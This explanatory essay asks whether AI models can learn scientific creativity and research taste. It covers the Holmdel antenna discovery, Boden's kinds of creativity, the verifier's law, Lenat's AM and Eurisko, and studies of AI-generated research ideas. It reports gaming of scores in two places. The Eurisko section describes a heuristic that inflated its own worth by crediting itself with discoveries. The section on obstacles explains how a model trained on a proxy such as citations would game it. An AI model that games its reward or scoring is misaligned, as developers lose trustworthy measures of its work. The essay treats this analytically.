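# Can AI models acquire scientific creativity, research taste and an eye for discrepancies, and can they train these abilities in environments they build themselves?

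## What do creativity, research taste and noticing discrepancies mean in science?

Scientific creativity is the ability to produce ideas that are both new and useful to a field. Research taste is the ability to judge which problems are worth pursuing, which experiments to run and what their results mean. An eye for discrepancies is the ability to notice when a result doesn't match what theory, other data or the stated method would lead one to expect.

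Carrying out an experiment competently is a different skill from creativity, research taste or noticing discrepancies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgement in AI systems, separates research taste from implementation, which means writing code, debugging and running experiments. AI systems reportedly already do a large amount of implementation work inside the leading AI companies. Researchers have many tests for implementation but far fewer for judgement. In practice the abilities overlap, and telling them apart requires a well-documented case.

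### The noise in the Holmdel antenna

In 1963 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, took over a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna that colleagues had built to receive signals bounced off the Echo satellite. They wanted to measure the faint halo of radio emission around our galaxy at a wavelength of 21 cm, as Wilson explained in his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978). They planned to test the antenna first at 7.35 cm, where the halo should be too weak to detect and a working instrument would pick up only known sources of noise.

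Radio astronomers express the strength of noise as the temperature of a resistor that would deliver the same power. The known sources added up to 3.3 K, with 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 1 K from the antenna walls and the ground. The first recording showed about 7.5 K.

Others at Bell Laboratories had encountered a similar excess before. By Wilson's later estimate, a receiver that four engineers assembled in 1959 was about 3 K too hot. One of the four, E. A. Ohm, then measured 3.3 K more than he could account for in the Echo receiver. He assumed the true value lay where the error ranges of his measurement and prediction overlapped, and didn't investigate further. This was defensible, since the excess was smaller than his experimental errors.

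Penzias and Wilson could not dismiss the number so easily, because they had designed a better comparison. Penzias had built a reference source cooled with liquid helium, and Wilson a switch that connected the amplifier to either the reference or the antenna. Ohm had measured only the total noise of his system, whereas the switch let Penzias and Wilson isolate the antenna's share. The reference could not be colder than 4.2 K and the antenna was at least 2 K hotter than that, so the excess had to come from the antenna or from something beyond it.

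Whether to investigate the excess was a separate decision. It would have made the 21 cm measurement impossible, and John Bolton, the astronomer with whom Wilson had done his doctoral work, had singled out that measurement as the most important and the hardest in their plans, so they looked for the cause. They pointed the antenna at New York City and found no sign of man-made interference. They evicted a pair of pigeons and cleaned up after them, and later put aluminium tape over the riveted joints, but each step lowered the reading only slightly. The passing of a year also helped rule out a source inside the solar system, which would have changed its angle, and radiation from particles that a nuclear explosion had thrown into space in 1962, which would have faded. For part of that year they lived with the problem and made measurements that it did not affect, which was also a judgement about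 what deserved their time.

Penzias learned of a possible explanation from Bernard Burke of MIT, to whom he mentioned the noise while they were talking about other matters. Burke recalled hearing of theoretical work by P. J. E. Peebles in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. Dicke had suggested that a hot early phase of the universe might have left behind observable radiation. Peebles had calculated that its temperature would be at least 10 K, which was too high. After subtracting every known source of noise, Penzias and Wilson were left with 3.4 K, give or take 1 K. The two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson left the cosmology out of their letter because they had taken no part in that work.

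Ohm had the number, Penzias and Wilson saw that it could not be right and pursued it, and Dicke and Peebles had the idea that explained it. Having several of these pieces did not guarantee success. In 1964 the theorists Doroshkevich and Novikov calculated the leftover radiation and even cited Ohm's article, but they misunderstood it and concluded that the present temperature must be near zero. This is a participant's account of a successful discovery, and it leaves open how many unexplained excesses in other antennas had ordinary causes, such as pigeons.

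### Noticing that something is wrong

Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described the general pattern of such episodes. In most research, which he called normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a paradigm, roughly the theory and standard procedure that their field takes for granted. Discovery starts when a researcher notices an anomaly, a result that violates the paradigm's expectations. Researchers then explore the anomaly until the theory has changed enough that they would expect the result. Discovering a new sort of thing therefore means recognising both that it exists and what it is, which can happen years apart. Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays began when he noticed a screen glowing when it should not have, which at least one other investigator had seen without recognising its significance.

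Expectations both hide anomalies and reveal them. Kuhn illustrated the first effect with an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who showed people playing cards for very short times and then for gradually longer ones. Some cards were altered, such as a red six of spades. On short exposures, people nearly always identified these as normal cards, without apparent hesitation. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognize normal cards, more than a tenth of the altered cards still went unidentified. But someone without expectations would have had nothing to be surprised by, and Kuhn argued that more precise expectations make people more sensitive to anomalies. The antenna example supports him, since a reading of 7.5 K was strange only to people who could justify expecting 3.3 K.

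Most discrepancies don't overturn a theory, but they can still matter. For example, a number in a table may contradict the text beside it, or a score may be too good for the method that supposedly produced it. To notice either one, somebody has to work out what the result should have been and compare it with what was reported.

### Three kinds of creativity

Dicke's suggestion was the creative step in the antenna story, but it was less new than it looked. Wilson acknowledged that Alpher and Herman had predicted leftover radiation at 5 K in 1949. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and she distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. She is mostly interested in the first kind, because she wants to explain the thinking behind it. The second kind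 is a more demanding standard and matters more for a scientific field, since a model that rediscovers a known result adds nothing to the literature, even if it reached the result in an original way.

New ideas, on Boden's account, arise in three ways:

- *Combination* links familiar ideas that had little to do with each other, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- *Exploration* searches a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, for what those rules allow. Most of what even very original scientists do is exploration.
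- *Transformation* changes one of the rules. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring; Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

Boden concedes that the border between exploration and transformation is not sharp, since any change to a rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. The division still helps to make claims about AI more precise. Someone who says an AI system "had a new idea" may mean that it combined two known techniques in an untried way or that it changed how a field thinks, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

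Novelty alone is easy to produce, because a computer can keep combining stored concepts for as long as it runs. Boden (1998), in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, expected evaluating ideas to be harder for AI than generating them. Creativity depends on research taste for this evaluation.

### Strategic and experimental taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for several different things. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses it to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, extends it to the intuitions and judgements behind ambiguous decisions throughout a project, and argues that people can learn it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, so their definition includes a good deal of creativity. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*,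 score a model by how often it agrees with the preferences of experienced researchers. A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so whether AI has taste depends on which definition is used.

*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, makes the most useful division, between strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is judgment about which problems and directions to pursue. Tactical taste is judgment about which experiments to run on a given problem and how to interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn call this second kind experimental taste, which is a clearer name.

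Bolton showed strategic taste when he singled out the 21 cm measurement. The helium reference, the switch and the checks that eliminated one source of noise after another came from experimental taste. Noticing a discrepancy is partly a matter of experimental taste, because interpreting a result properly requires seeing when it doesn't fit. It can also reopen the strategic question, since someone then has to decide whether the discrepancy is worth a year of work. Researchers often find out within days whether an experiment was a good choice, but it may take years to find out whether a problem was.

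### How language models learn

Whether an AI system could acquire these abilities depends on how it learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network first trained to predict text. Given the words "the antenna was hotter than we", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the word that came next in the source, say "expected", becomes slightly more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing gives the model a broad knowledge of what scientists have written.

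Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model tries things, receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts it towards what scored well. Suppose that it writes eight solutions to an algebra problem and two of them reach the right answer. Those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. In the method that Tong and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

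advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from, so the model needs problems that it solves only some of the time.

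The reward can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer or outcome is right. Such a reward is called a verifiable reward. For example, a unit test for a program that sorts lists can input 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. Tong and colleagues name known answers, unit tests and formal checkers as the usual verifiers, and credit them with large gains in mathematics and programming.

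For many tasks no such check exists, but developers can train a reward model instead. For example, people compare two summaries of the same article and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions become the reward for the model that writes the summaries. That model therefore learns to write summaries that people are predicted to prefer, which may or may not be better summaries.

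An environment is the setting a model acts in, with rules, feedback and a way to score the outcome. TasteVal's tasks have all of these, although Jaffe and Sherburn built them to test models rather than train them. Each task comes with instructions, datasets and scoring code. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result, and the model plans the next one. This continues until the model has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. The scoring code then grades the submission on test data the model has not seen.

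One can imagine an environment of this sort for the Holmdel antenna, with a simulated instrument, a hidden fault and a reward for finding it. It is much less clear how scoring code could have rewarded Bolton's choice of measurement in 1963, or Dicke's idea before anyone had a measurement to compare it with.

Three questions remain about current AI models. How well can they produce original ideas, judge research and notice results that do not fit? Which of these abilities can training improve, and with what reward? Can models provide this training themselves by inventing the tasks, building the environments and scoring the outcomes?

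## Why are these abilities hard to define and train?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and it works best with many thousands of attempts. Scores for research judgement are scarce, arrive late and mean little individually. This has several causes, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

### What gets in the way

The value of an idea may show only years later. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Training works by repetition, so such a delay slows it greatly. A ten-second check could run almost 16 million times in a row during one five-year study. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 review by Zitnik and four co-authors, draws the same contrast between mathematics, where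 checking a candidate solution takes very few resources, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

When the outcome does arrive, it is weak evidence of how good the choice was. Suppose one researcher picks problems that work out 30% of the time and another picks problems that work out 20% of the time, which is a large difference in taste. Someone who sees one success without knowing whose it was should be only 60% confident that it came from the better researcher. Telling the two apart by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power) would take roughly 290 projects from each, which is more than most scientists choose in a career.

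A research project also involves hundreds of decisions, and it isn't obvious which ones made it succeed. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training method described above, gives every step in an attempt the same advantage when only the final outcome earns a reward. If a project succeeded because clever experiments made up for a poor choice of problem, training would reinforce the choice as well as the experiments. Such mistakes average out over thousands of algebra problems, but nobody can run enough five-year projects for that to happen.

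Directions that nobody tried leave no record. A training program can collect eight attempts at an algebra problem and compare them, but it can't rerun the events of 1964 with different choices. Ohm's decision not to investigate his extra 3.3 K looks like a missed opportunity only because Penzias and Wilson later investigated theirs. If they had blamed the pigeons and moved on, the record would contain reports of a few slightly noisy receivers and no sign of a missed discovery. A model can learn from the history of science which of the directions people took succeeded, but not which of the neglected ones would have, and it may wrongly treat neglect as a sign of low value.

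Papers give an incomplete account of the directions that people did try. Researchers are more likely to publish what worked, and they give reasons that hold up in print, which may not be the hunches they started from. If a laboratory tries ten ideas and writes up only the one that succeeds, a model that learns from the paper gets no record of the nine failures.

Some reasons are missing because nobody could have put them into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought that scientists pass on much of their skill as craftsmen do, by working alongside apprentices. If developers reward good judgement using written criteria, those criteria will miss whatever experts can't articulate.

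Machine learning can capture tacit knowledge, however. Face recognition software learns from labelled photographs without anyone writing down the rule. Research taste is harder to learn this way because experienced researchers often disagree about which of two projects is better, whereas people agree on whose face is in a photograph.

Finally, a model can game any fixed measure of scientific value. Developers who can't measure value directly might reward a proxy such as citations, which tracks value to some degree among the papers that people normally write. Training then reinforces anything that raises the proxy, including papers on fashionable topics that nobody needs. A grader that ranks existing work accurately can therefore still fail as a reward, because it must also be right about anything new the model might produce. Developers can revise the measure when it fails, but to notice the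 failure they need the judgement that the measure was supposed to replace.

### The verifier's law

Many tasks have a solve-verify asymmetry, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task trainable, which the table applies to three tasks.

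| Property | Contest maths problem with an answer key | Finding an error that someone planted in a dataset | Choosing a research problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No, it may take years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | No, each one needs a project |
| The score tracks quality closely | Yes | Mostly, though the data may contain genuine errors too | No |
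| Solutions fall on a scale from worse to better | Only by averaging over many problems | Only by averaging over many datasets | Perhaps, but people dispute the scale |

Wei also argues that preparation can make a task easier to check than to solve. Planting an error does this, because whoever plants it knows the right answer in advance.

The law therefore predicts uneven progress in scientific judgement. Models should become good at noticing planted discrepancies, and at choosing experiments when a score follows within hours, as in TasteVal, but they should lag in strategic taste. Progress in creativity should be mixed. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score well, can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. One good answer to an unsolved problem like this is valuable even if the system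 has learned nothing general. Zitnik credits methods of this kind with improving bounds on problems that had been open for decades, but people chose those problems and decided what would count as an improvement.

Wei states the law more strongly than his evidence supports. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks are a biased sample, since they mostly exclude the tasks the law predicts AI will fail. Wei also gives no measurement to support his claim that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability. The law fits the history of the field well as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that a task without a good verifier is impossible to learn.

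### Is the missing verifier the whole explanation?

Models have improved faster at mathematics and coding than at long-term research taste. An obvious explanation is the verifier's law, which holds that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check. A rival explanation gives more weight to agency, meaning how much control a model has over what it explores before it receives feedback.

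One argument is that a perfect reward can't be necessary, because scientists acquire judgement from noisy and partial feedback. They develop an internal evaluator, a sense of whether a half-finished attempt is going well, which the outside world only needs to correct occasionally. A model can develop one too in mathematics and coding, because it can check its own intermediate steps, for example by trying a conjecture on a small case or checking whether a program handles an empty list.

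Research directions allow fewer such checks. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so researchers have to think in larger units, the way a chess player thinks about king safety instead of every legal move. Researchers can tell only in hindsight whether a new concept was a good unit to think in.

The next step in the argument is that training improves whatever the learner did to bring about the outcome. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked around a chamber while the other rode through the same scenes in a small gondola. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided movement. A language model learning to predict text is like the kitten in the gondola, because its guesses don't affect what it reads next. Reinforcement learning later lets it act, but usually on problems that developers have chosen, so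 it learns to solve problems it is given. The last step is that this later training mostly sharpens what the model learned from predicting text. If all this is right, models need to choose their own questions from as early in training as possible.

Part of this argument restates the verifier's law. Testing a conjecture on a small case and running a program on an empty list are both forms of verification. Models can learn from noisy feedback, but only with the resources calculated above, and only if the errors cancel out. Averaging cannot correct a reward that always favours fashionable topics.

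The claims about passive learning and late training also look too strong. Language models learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning from text they didn't choose. Late training can change behaviour a great deal. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a simple rule-based reward, the model's answers grew from a few hundred tokens (word fragments) to about ten thousand, and its accuracy on contest mathematics rose. It is hard to say whether this was a new ability or a sharper version of an old one.

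A version of the kitten experiment could test whether agency matters for AI models. One model would choose its own research questions and learn from the results, while an identical copy would train on a record of the same questions and results. If only the first model got better at choosing questions, agency would matter in its own right. Until someone runs such a comparison, agency is a plausible additional bottleneck, but poor feedback has more evidence behind it.

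### Hand-written rules of interest

One way to avoid the delay is to score how interesting an idea looks now, without waiting to see what it leads to. Lenat (1976) tried this for mathematics in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*. His program, also called AM, started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed tasks, some created new concepts, and others estimated how interesting a concept was. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, carried out the one with the best reasons, and added any resulting new tasks to the list.

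*Heuristics* (1979), an appendix listing AM's rules in English, shows what "interesting" meant in practice. A concept became more interesting if AM derived it again by a new route, and it was boring if several attempts had found only a couple of examples. A thing could even count as interesting because it was the only one of its kind with no interesting features.

Another rule was to look at the extremes of a scale. Ranking numbers by how many divisors they have puts the primes at the low end. AM reached natural numbers, multiplication and primes this way, and it produced the conjecture that every number has a unique prime factorization. By Lenat's own account, AM discovered no mathematics on its own that was new to humanity.

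AM then stopped making progress, and Lenat's explanation for this changed over time. In his thesis, he blamed a lack of new heuristics, since rules that suited sets were less helpful for the number theory AM had moved into. Seven years later, in *EURISKO*, he decided that AM had been exploring short programs in Lisp, the programming language that stored its concepts. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept. Once the definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, most changes produced meaningless ones. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also concluded that the choice of representation was crucial.

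Others doubted how much the program had done by itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced the leap from sets to numbers to a rule that replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of equal length became identical. Lenat recognised what these lists stood for and named them "Numbers". The rule worked only once because it couldn't process the kind of concept it had produced.

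Dietterich (1987) noted in *Lenat's AM program* that Lenat and his co-authors had published three different explanations and rigorously tested none of them. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts simply generated a space full of interesting mathematics, so the heuristics hardly mattered. As evidence, he cited a student, Weimin Shen, whose operators rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force. One of Lenat's own experiments suggests a middle position. When he gave every concept the same initial worth, AM got noticeably worse but did not collapse.

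Eurisko, AM's successor, treated heuristics as concepts that it could modify like any others. Its best-known success was in a war game whose players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko, which had used much of its 1,300 hours of computing to simulate battles, arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured. Eurisko won, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Every morning Lenat had removed heuristics that he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked, and he attributed 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program.

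Lenat openly acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game's rules, not truths about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. When a ship needed a crew of 99, Eurisko gave it 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The program gamed its own scoring too. One new heuristic quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

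These successes fit the verifier's law, since simulated battles gave Eurisko a quick and clear score. In elementary mathematics, where it had to rely on its own estimates of what was interesting, it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Heuristics were also harder to change than mathematical definitions. Most changes made a heuristic useless until Lenat broke the code from pieces of about 60 lines into pieces of about three. He also pointed out that a program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator might rediscover Newton's laws but wouldn't discover Einstein's.

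Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*. If he is right, rules for judging what is interesting will work best where new discoveries resemble old ones, so they will be least reliable for the ideas that change a field most.

### Interest as compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on artificial curiosity, proposed a definition that needs no hand-written rules. A learner that has found a pattern in its data can store the data in fewer bits, because it can store the pattern plus whatever the pattern fails to predict. Interest is the number of bits saved when the learner improves its model:

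interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Consider three sets of data, where the bits include those that describe the pattern itself.

| Data | Bits before | Bits after | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Data with a regularity that the learner has just discovered | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Data with a pattern that the learner already knew | 100 | 100 | 0 |

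The noise row shows why the definition is better than rewarding surprise. A learner rewarded for surprise could watch television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. A learner that follows Schmidhuber's rule stops watching, because static offers no compression progress. It also moves on from data it has mastered. That leaves material it can currently learn to make sense of, which is a reasonable description of what curious people look for.

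But the formula also rewards learnable trivia. The bus timetable of a distant town has regularities, and a learner that works them out might also shorten its description of the timetable from 1,000 bits to 600. Under the formula, this is as interesting as a law of nature that saves 400 bits. A real law would score higher over a long enough period, because it would go on to compress many other observations, but waiting for that brings back the delay the formula was supposed to avoid. The excess noise at Holmdel, for example, was one unexplained number at the time, and explaining it would have saved only a few bits in the antenna's records.

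The score also depends on the learner. A model that rediscovers a textbook result scores as high as one that finds something new to science, so compression progress rewards ideas that are new to the learner, the kind of novelty that interested Boden. Nobody knows how much compression will improve until the learning has happened, so a researcher choosing between two projects still has to guess which one will produce the improvement.

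### Borrowing a sense of interest from language models

Developers can now also use a language model to judge what is interesting, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text by people who found some things interesting and ignored others. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* described two such systems in 2024, both from Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

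Intelligent Go-Explore improved on an earlier program that kept an archive of the situations it had reached in a game and returned to promising ones. The earlier program picked these using hand-coded rules, such as preferring places it had rarely visited. The new version used GPT-4 to decide which situations were promising, what to try next and whether the result was new enough to keep. In a text game about collecting coins, it won 22 of 25 games, and the four methods it was compared with won none. Those methods had no archive, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-4's judgments about what was interesting.

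OMNI-EPIC used language models to invent training tasks. One model wrote a new task as code for a physics simulator, starting from an earlier task such as kicking a ball through posts. Another model judged whether the new task was novel, useful and neither too easy nor too hard. If the task passed, a simulated robot practised it through reinforcement learning, and the task joined an archive of possible starting points for later tasks. The system produced over 200 tasks, including clearing dishes from restaurant tables, before the team stopped it because of the computing cost.

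Outside researchers liked the work but questioned how far it could go. Jakob Foerster of Oxford told Science News that the systems were not truly open-ended, because their language models had learned from human data and no longer changed. Julian Togelius of New York University called language models "super normie" because they roughly average the internet, though he thought this might help to find things that are new but not too new. Average taste is less obviously helpful in science, since a judge who had it might well have agreed with Ohm that 3.3 K was within the error.

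Some later researchers, including Tong and colleagues, trained a model's judgement of research ideas directly instead of relying on what it had absorbed from text. Others still let the model invent its own tasks but took the reward from a verifier, which gave a more reliable signal but limited the tasks to those it could check.

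## Do current models produce original scientific ideas?

Language models can write research proposals that experts find novel, and they have very probably produced new mathematical proofs. But their proposals look worse once someone carries them out, and in almost every real success a person chose the question.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

The first large comparison of human and AI ideas favoured the AI. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each within ten days. They gave the same topics and template to a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style so that the prose wouldn't reveal its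 source, and 79 researchers reviewed the proposals blind.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up under three ways of analysing the reviews. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could have been chance. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

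There was reason for doubt even then, because the program's ideas were being compared with researchers' ordinary ideas and not their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores closely followed scores for novelty and excitement but had almost no relation to feasibility, so an idea that sounded new could do well even if nobody could make it work.

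In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the earlier study to carry out. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers had three months and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

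| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, these differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI advantage disappeared, but not whether the human ideas were better.

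Experts' scores before execution were mostly only weakly related to the scores afterwards, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. Experts were not good at predicting from a proposal how the project would turn out. This result is less prominent but matters more for anyone who hopes to use expert ratings as a reward, and it is a reason for caution about every study that stops at the proposal.

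Both studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. They also covered a narrow range of research, mostly new ways of prompting language models, which Si and colleagues chose because people could carry out such projects with few resources.

### Predicting what a field does next

Comparing proposals with what researchers later did avoids relying on experts' first impressions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will respond to an action) and automated research. Agents, which are language models that plan and act in several steps, searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January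 and August 2026.

They used two measures of agreement. One, citation matching, calculates the overlap between two reference lists as the number of shared references divided by the number of different references across both lists. If a proposal cites 10 papers, a published paper cites 20, and 5 are on both lists, there are 25 different references and the overlap is 5/25, or 20%. The measure pairs each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal. The score is high only if both sets of pairs overlap well, so a thousand proposals that all imitate the same paper would score badly.

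To match ideas, a language model breaks each abstract into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then compares each 2026 paper with the five proposals most similar to it and records which parts the paper shares with at least one of them. A match counts for more when it is on a part that papers rarely share. Among papers on machine learning systems, about 43% shared a motivation with another 2026 paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a match on the approach gets almost four times the weight of a match on the motivation.

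Human researchers duplicate little of each other's work, so agents shouldn't be expected to score near 100%. Compared with one another, the 2026 papers averaged about 19% on citation matching and 12% on idea matching. The agents scored roughly 5% on citations and 2% on ideas, which is 26% and 18% of the human level. No group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

Giving agents more information barely helped. Some received only a description of the field, some received a topic, some saw a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, and others could read what other agents had proposed. Agents that saw the list had the worst citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons. When Zhong and colleagues increased some groups from 300 proposals to as many as 5,188, the scores rose slightly and then levelled off.

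The agents found the field's problems more often than its solutions. For example, one 2026 paper addressed delays in language models that are split into many "experts" and use only a few for each word. The delays occur when a needed expert has to be loaded from slower memory. The paper's solution was to retrain the part of the model that picks experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need, which is also a reasonable approach. Published papers also agree with each other more on problems than on approaches, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of two models that Zhong and colleagues examined this way, the shortfall on approaches and plans was larger than this would explain.

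### Would an original idea match anything?

A low matching score could be a sign of originality. For example, a 1963 proposal to look for radiation left over from the early universe would probably have matched very little of what radio astronomers published in 1964.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking eleven reviewers to judge 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which were which. Half of the proposals shared at least a research problem with a paper, and the other half had no match. The papers were split the same way. If the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they should have done at least as well as the matched ones.

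They scored about the same overall, at 38 points out of 100 against 39, while the published papers scored about 50. But reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed, at 47 points against 54. In the one area and model that Zhong and colleagues checked, the unmatched proposals overlapped with the earlier literature less than the 2026 papers did, so there, at least, they weren't copies of older work.

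This is weaker evidence against the objection than it first appears. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, which a proposal cannot do. That probably inflated the papers' expected success. The review was also only partly blind, since reviewers correctly labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of the reviews of those proposals, and wrongly labelled real papers as AI-generated in 39% of the reviews of those papers. Neither problem explains why unmatched proposals did worse than matched ones, but that comparison used 48 proposals in each group and relied on the kind of judgement that Si and colleagues found unreliable.

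The average would still be low if one of the 48 unmatched proposals was brilliant and the others were poor, and the brilliant one would matter most. The review supports the claim that most unmatched proposals are weaker ideas, but it cannot rule out a few exceptional ones.

Matching was also a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas of the six models and received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one of the lowest matching scores, yet reviewers gave its proposals 47 overall, slightly below the published papers, and rated them above the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. These ratings are rough, with 16 proposals per model, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if matching measured good taste. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement with a field doesn't make research better. Their benchmark measures how well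 models anticipate a community's choices, which is narrower than research taste as defined at the start.

The comparison also favors the human researchers. They could read other work from 2026 while writing their 2026 papers, and many were continuing their own projects. A fairer test would give human researchers the same frozen literature and the same amount of time as the models, and see how well their proposals matched.

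Finally, Zhong and colleagues did not test the best models available. They tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Haiku and Flash-Lite are the small, cheap versions in their families, and none of the six is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent had 20 steps and could read only abstracts. The two models from 2025 matched more ideas than the four from 2026, which suggests that any 2026 papers in the newer models' training data did not help them. The result also gives no sign that newer models are better at this task, though a flagship model with days to work might be.

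### How alike the ideas are

If thousands of laboratories get ideas from the same few models, the models' shared tendencies could narrow the range of ideas across a whole field. A single researcher's narrow habits do little harm, because other researchers have different habits.

An early sign of this came from Si and colleagues, whose program generated 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for something different. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests in general, found similar repetition between models, with an average similarity of 71% to 82% between their answers. Such figures come from turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely two lists point in the same direction.

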